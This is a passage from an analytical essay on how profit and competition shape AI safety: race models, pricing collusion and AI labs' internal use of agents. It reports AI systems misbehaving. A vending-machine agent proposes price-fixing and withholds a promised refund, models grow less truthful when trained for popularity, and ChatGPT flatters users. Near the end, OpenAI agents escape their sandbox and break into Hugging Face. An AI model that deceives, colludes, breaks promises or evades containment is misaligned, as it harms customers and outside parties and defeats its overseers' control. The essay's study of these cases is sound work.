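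The effect on society is less certain. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which shows why companies like ranking by engagement, but there was no measurable change in how polarised they were. Three months may be too short to see an effect, and changing some people's feeds doesn't reveal what would happen if everyone's changed. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the stronger claims about how these algorithms have affected democracy.

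OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 had a similar cause. OpenAI said it had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, and the new signal weakened the existing signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery.

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that, in a trial before the release, users were more likely to return to the new version daily. OpenAI withdrew it after public ridicule and complaints, but its flattery was crude and easy to notice. A milder version that pleased users just as much might have stayed in use.

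### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less honest when they learn from what sells. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Another language model simulated twenty readers with different personalities, and each reader chose the message they preferred. The first model was then trained on the message that the majority chose. In a second version of the method, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. It was instructed to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards a stronger model, GPT-4o, checked new messages for false or harmful content.

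The results below are for the second method. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
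| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article said at least 78. El and Zou also found that, after training, both models used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in social media posts. Llama's posts were the only exception to the general pattern, becoming more accurate as they became more popular.

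The effects are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 14% is the relative increase in Llama's share of misleading pitches, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. More deception also did not always come with higher sales. With the simpler method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved.

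El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The gain in persuasiveness therefore extended beyond simulated customers, at least for sales. Nobody has repeated the test with real voters. The experiment is good evidence that selecting messages for popularity can make a model less truthful, even when it is instructed to be truthful. But the models were small and the results were mixed, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial product.

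### Pricing algorithms

Prices offer a more exact test of what profit-seeking software learns, because economists can calculate what the price would be under ordinary competition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, each designed only to raise its own profit. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. If one program cut its price, the other made the undercutting unprofitable by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

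Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, more than any real shop could run, but there is some evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in their pricing, so the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

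Language models can set prices above the competitive level without long training in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. For instance, the agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume.

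*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 managed a vending-machine business. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, the model proposed price-fixing to its competitors. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. The model showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real money. But a shopkeeper could give much the same instruction without wanting the model to fix prices or withhold promised refunds.

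### When does profit pay for safety?

Some safety work is profitable. A model that invents facts is a worse product, and banks hesitate to use one for important work, so the company that solves the problem will gain customers. Concern for reputation can also discipline companies, as OpenAI found when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. Courts sometimes discipline them too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave him false information about refunds.

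Trout argues that markets deal much better with harm to a company's customers than with harm to outsiders. Customers who can see that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or go elsewhere. But customers can't always see this. For example, users of the fictional email assistant didn't notice what it was doing to them. Outsiders can't put the same pressure on a company because they aren't buying from it. If an AI system escapes during a test and attacks other people's computers, the victims may never have dealt with the company, and only the law can make the company pay.

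Firms have the least commercial incentive to prevent rare disasters, because work that prevents one doesn't make the product noticeably better in the years when nothing happens. As evidence that AI companies neglect such work, Trout cites press reports that they rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or completed them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey doesn't show how much priority would be enough, which weakens it as evidence of neglect.

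A company has a selfish reason to fear a medium-sized disaster. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry, and a serious AI accident might do the same to AI companies. This fear would encourage caution, but each company would bear only part of the damage it did to the industry. Governments may also rescue a company they consider too important to fail, which would reduce what it stands to lose.

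The argument that profit pays for safety is therefore convincing for harms that are frequent, visible and that the company can afford to compensate, especially when they fall on customers. It is much weaker for a rare disaster, such as an existential catastrophe, that would strike outsiders and cost more than the company is worth.

### How large are the known harms?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic once it affects about a tenth of the world's population. None of the real cases comes close to harm on that scale. Facebook's ranking formula reached well over a tenth of humanity, but its effect on most users was probably slight, and the company could change the formula with an update. The pricing programs cost customers money, but regulators can stop the practice and courts can sometimes recover the losses.

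Harm from commercial products would reach existential scale only if a single product caused a worldwide disaster before anyone could withdraw it, or if small effects added up over many products and years until people could no longer reverse them. The social media and flattery cases mainly concern the second possibility, and they are weak evidence for it because the companies did reverse course. The argument about limited assets explains why a company might release a product of the first kind, but it doesn't show that anyone will be able to build one.

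### Which risks do large companies acknowledge?

If companies pay attention mainly to harms that would cost them money, their public documents should show it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 from the next 900. It checked 539 documents, such as annual reports and company web pages, against a list of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first sorting, and people reviewed every classification. A company got credit for recognising a risk even if it described no response.

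Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the top 1,000, the estimate is 62%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Among the top 100, the most commonly acknowledged risks were discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud (29%) and loss of privacy (26%). Only four companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or copy itself. None acknowledged that AI could concentrate power among those who control it.

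Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts from an earlier study. They found no clear relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts thought their industry was vulnerable to it, but no more likely if the experts thought the companies were responsible for addressing it. For example, of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, eleven acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment.

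This is roughly what we would expect from the profit motive, since a cyberattack or a discrimination lawsuit costs the company itself money. Some of the omissions may have more innocent explanations. A food manufacturer has little reason to discuss the concentration of power in its annual report, and a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange. Even so, none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which the experts placed among the five most severe.

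## Does competition make deployment more dangerous?

A company without rivals loses only time if it delays a release to finish safety tests, but a company with rivals may also lose the market. Many people conclude that competing AI companies will deploy systems sooner, and with less testing, than any of them would choose to on its own. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races to find out which assumptions this conclusion depends on, though the models can't show how large the danger is.

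### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

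A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the project succeeds with probability s and the team then gains e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

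s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If that comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

More teams therefore mean less safety, since a team that will probably lose has little reason to protect a success it doesn't expect to have. Greater enmity has the same effect. A higher μ makes the race safer, because skill then decides more of it and a team gains little by skimping. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

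| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information raised the risk. A team has a reason to drop precautions if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. Adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. At μ = 10, going from two such teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. If enmity and μ are both low, however, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

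The teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. Real companies watch their rivals for years and adjust, which can reverse the model's result about information.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the 2013 model, every team races. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask when firms would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though it isn't worth having. AGI is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

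Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected payoff for them. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive.

An example with invented numbers shows how racing to build AGI can be rational even when it is dangerous. Suppose two evenly matched firms could each build AGI. Safe AGI is worth 100 to its builder, a catastrophe means a loss of 300 for each firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 70 − 90 = −20 on average, so both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm is going ahead anyway, the other expects to lose 90 by staying out. Joining the race gives it an even chance of winning, which cuts its expected loss to 55. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where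 she works: other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also raises the risk depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so limiting their computing power could increase the risk. According to the article from UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

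Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion: the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether rivals race. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, then

leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

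A player deciding whether to go first compares the two lines. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels. The player therefore deploys whenever πV is greater than I, even if D is large enough to make the leader's payoff negative. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows with D.

Players who think their AI is safer than their rivals' have even more reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%, then letting the rival go first raises its expected loss by a tenth of D, the loss from a catastrophe. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more urgent winning seems. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

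The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy regardless of what the player does. If the rival would wait too, waiting would avoid the catastrophe, and D would count in full. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. The models therefore differ more in whether a firm that holds back can expect its rival to do the same than in how firms value a catastrophe.

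### When would both firms wait?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model competition between two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development. It rises by one unit a year at full speed and stays constant during a pause. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which are all the firms care about.

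Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate a, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate b, with a greater than b. In the simplest case the hazard above the threshold is a constant h. Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. If they pace, meaning that they develop no faster than safety does, their profits grow at g(a − b) a year without risk. If they race, profits grow at a − b, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. In multiples of this year's profit, the two plans are worth

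pacing: 1/(r − g(a − b))

racing: 1/(r + h − (a − b))

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

If g = 0.5, a = 0.30 and b = 0.20, then a − b is 0.10, and profits grow by 10% a year with racing and 5% with pacing. A hazard of 5% a year cancels the difference. At a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth ten years of current profit and racing is worth 7.7.

A threshold of 5% a year is alarmingly high. At 4% a year, both firms would still prefer to race, even though the chance of a disaster within twenty years would be about 55%. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the rest of society.

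Even when the hazard is above 5%, a firm can't get the better outcome by slowing down on its own, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. If two firms are level and one slows, the other moves ahead at full speed, so the danger is unchanged and the cautious firm has only lost profits. A firm with a small lead can keep everyone safe by holding at the threshold, but only until its rival catches up. Holding gives up (1 − g)a in growth, so against a rival that never slows, a short pause is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)a, which is 15% a year in the example.

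If the hazard is below 5%, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own plan, but permanent pacing from the threshold is not. Between 5% and 15%, both are equilibria, so two firms in identical circumstances could end up in either. Each paces if it expects the other to pace, and races if it expects a race. The threat of a race can keep both firms pacing, since each knows its rival will respond if it stops. Above 15%, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing regardless of circumstances no longer is.

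A high hazard still doesn't guarantee a pause if capabilities are already well above the threshold, because the danger continues while the firms wait. In the example, with a hazard of 8%, two evenly matched firms would wait at most about 2.3 years for safety to catch up, and would race if it needed longer.

Pacing also requires each firm to know what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out, the lead is too large to close. In the example, pacing can survive a delay of up to a year between development and deployment if the hazard is 6% a year, but only six months if it is 5.5%. Frontier developers have used new models internally for weeks or months before release, so on these invented numbers secrecy would prevent pacing only when pacing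 was barely worthwhile anyway. Higher stakes would shorten the delay that pacing can survive.

This reverses the 2013 result about information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use it to catch a rival that breaks the arrangement. However, a race may make its participants more secretive, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, and so make the race harder to stop.

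### How much of the speed comes from rivalry?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much faster labs would advance AI if they competed than if they followed a common rule. His scenario follows three labs from the time an AI system can do the engineering work of machine learning until one surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs divide their computing power among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so delay makes each later stage less dangerous, but every extra month prolongs the danger from existing systems.

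The three labs in Gan's model have two incentives to go too fast. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership, an incentive he calls the contest. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, since the danger falls on all three. He removes each incentive separately and compares the results with a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
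|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. His assumption that computing power doubles every six months helps explain the tiny research shares. A lab that almost stops its research can resume it later with far more computing power and safety knowledge.

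Racing carries 69 percentage points more risk than the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. But if the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest eliminates only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the labs' neglect of danger reinforce each other, so a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take larger risks for the same prize. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the labs' neglect of danger becomes the more important cause.

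One lab's restraint reduces the risk relatively little. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three. The number of labs matters more. Two labs take about 28 months with a 53% risk, and four take less than 15 months with an 81% risk.

Open source would end the contest in this model, because no lab could get ahead if all of them published their discoveries about capabilities immediately. Any lab's research would also move all of them forward, so each would have to account for the full danger. They would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan warns that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the results too. His model also leaves out deliberate misuse of what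 the labs publish, because the only danger it covers is loss of control over AI.

All these figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model isn't independent evidence that the contest is strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs behave as he assumes. The finding that a common rule would be slower and safer holds in most of his checks, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the inputs.

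### What people and companies have done

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

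The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's recklessness, but setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so it didn't test how people behave when a disaster would hurt both players.

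The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 is more relevant but harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic Eases AI Safety Restrictions to Avoid Slowing Development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the reasoning in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where slowing alone gains some time for a leader but achieves nothing for a firm that is level with its rival. Still, a company that wanted to relax its rules for other reasons could have given the same explanation.

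By September the industry was publicly discussing a common slowdown. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support for pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

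Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would say much the same, since a firm that would lose by slowing alone can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. But Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company with either motive would support common rules, so we can't tell from its statements which one it has. The commitment to outside evaluators is more informative. It would give rivals a way to check on hidden capabilities, which pacing requires, although it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

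Pauses are better evidence than essays because they cost money. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company stopped some of its training for deployment during two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* (2026) describes a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

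These pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own agents broke into or probed outsiders' computers. They are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, because a firm that cared only about its lead would not have stopped voluntarily. They are also some evidence against Tan's claim that smaller disasters would fail to slow the race. But a break-in can bring a company lawsuits and lose it customers, so a pause after one doesn't show that the company would take the same care over the risk of a worldwide catastrophe.

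The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. The September pause had no announced end date, and if it lasts for months while competitors keep training, it will be much harder to reconcile with the models. As of October 2026, no company has had a binding assurance that its rivals would slow down too. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary and, as Gan points out, set no limit on speed.

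### Arguments on the other side

Rivalry and a shared danger don't always produce a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favour pacing. Convincing evidence of danger might therefore lead two rival firms to slow down without any government telling them to, but both have to believe it. If one thinks the hazard is 8% a year and the other thinks it is 3%, the second will want to race even if it trusts the first completely. Companies disagree a great deal about the danger, and this could prevent a slowdown as easily as greed could.

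Having fewer competitors might make AI development safer, but it would concentrate power. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and in Gan's scenario going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points. Neither calculation includes the danger of leaving a very powerful technology in the hands of two companies, or of whichever government controls them. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too, so a merger that lowered the risk of an accident could raise the total risk. Mergers would also leave customers with fewer companies to switch to.

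A common rule could slow every company without reducing the number of companies. It would have to avoid creating a cartel, though, because competitors who agree to hold back a product usually do so at their customers' expense. Gan notes that under American antitrust guidance, joint work on standards is judged by its overall effects, not automatically forbidden. He suggests treating standards for safety and pace differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is reasonable, but companies that meet regularly to discuss how fast to develop their products would have many chances to discuss prices too.

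Talk of a race can also help to create one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several researchers, including Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, for the view that the language of a race may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. This could happen in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where each firm does what it expects the other to do. There is a precedent in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had been ahead, but by then it had begun building missiles faster.

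When an AI company says it must hurry because its competitors will never stop, it gives those competitors a reason to hurry too. By the same logic, the September 2026 statements supporting pacing could make a slowdown more likely, but only if rival companies believe them. Those companies would have better grounds for believing them if outside evaluators had access to unreleased models.

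## What happens when AI companies put their own systems to work?

A frontier developer can start using a new model as soon as training produces a working version, without setting a price, building an app or finishing the tests it would run before a public release. Much of its staff's work is programming, which these models do well. The first organisation to use a powerful model on a large scale is therefore usually the one that made it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

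Outsiders can see little of how AI companies use their own systems. When a public product misbehaves, customers complain and journalists test it, as they did when ChatGPT began flattering its users in 2025. An internal model has no customers, and people outside the company may not know it exists. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Each company can therefore choose what the public learns. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for rivals to agree on a slowdown.

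### The research loop

The internal use that causes the most concern is AI research. Agents write code and run experiments, which speeds up the work of building a better model, and that model then does more of the research. Researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor with little or no human help.

One fear is that capabilities would grow faster than safety research and laws could adjust. Another is that people would lose track of what the systems are doing, because AI agents write more and more code and a company's staff can read only so much of it in a day. If a model that has learned to cheat on tests whenever it can writes the training tasks for its successor, and similar models check those tasks, the successor may learn to cheat too without any person noticing.

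At Anthropic, people are already struggling to check everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the constraint there. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If an activity takes up a share p of a project's time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

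1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole project is only 1.56 times faster. Even instant coding would raise the figure to just 1.67, because the other 60% would take as long as before. To gain more, a company has to speed up the remaining work, including review. Human review catches flaws but takes time, so a company in a race has a reason to do less of it or to automate it.

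### When would the loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a network of causes and effects, with feedback loops through which better AI helps improve AI further. It measures the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the effect when the cause changes by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

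Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10% better model raises research output by 5%, an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose also that 5% more research output makes the next model 4% better than it would otherwise have been, an elasticity of 0.8. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so each gain leads to another that is 40% as large. The original 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were 1.2, the 10% would lead to 12%, then 14.4%, and each gain would be larger than the last. A shortage of computers for experiments would lower the first elasticity, and the second would fall if new discoveries became harder to make.

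*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. This growth could begin before anyone noticed an acceleration, because effects that grow by, say, 5% per cycle take about 14 cycles to double. Progress can also be very fast without this feedback, perhaps because a company has bought many more computers. The speed of progress alone is therefore a poor sign of whether the number is above 1.

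Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. A model might improve greatly on tests of AI research without getting much better at other economically valuable work. A fast feedback loop inside a company would then change the wider economy less than the model's test scores suggested.

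### What the companies measure

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates its AI research work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. When work reaches this level, Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" it. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution without people.

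Anthropic's index of how people and AI divide its work shows that Claude led 26% of it in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The index doesn't measure how fast the research advances. If people still lead the slowest steps, the index could rise a lot while research speeds up only a little.

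Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how much of this work people see. According to Raj, an automated monitor examines every action by the agents on the internal platform before it takes effect. In August it blocked more than 20,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That may be enough if the automated sorting is good, but people would probably not see a serious problem that it missed.

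Safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. The evaluators could then check figures that the public currently has to take on trust.

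OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. To check all the agents' work, each researcher would have had to review about three hours of it every hour, even while doing nothing else.

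Those hours measure how long the agents ran and may include a lot of wasted effort. OpenAI found that agents succeeded more often than in January, but over half of their successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, though they had more computing power. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, which is consistent with a loop that still depends on people at several points.

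Restricting one model may not slow the research much. When OpenAI put new limits on work with its Astra model in August, the computing power for training Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before it was fully automated.

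OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share part of this worry. Within days of the announcement about the research intern, he warned of growing dangers from faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products so it could measure the models' full abilities. It expected each agent to work alone on a sealed-off computer, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

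METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

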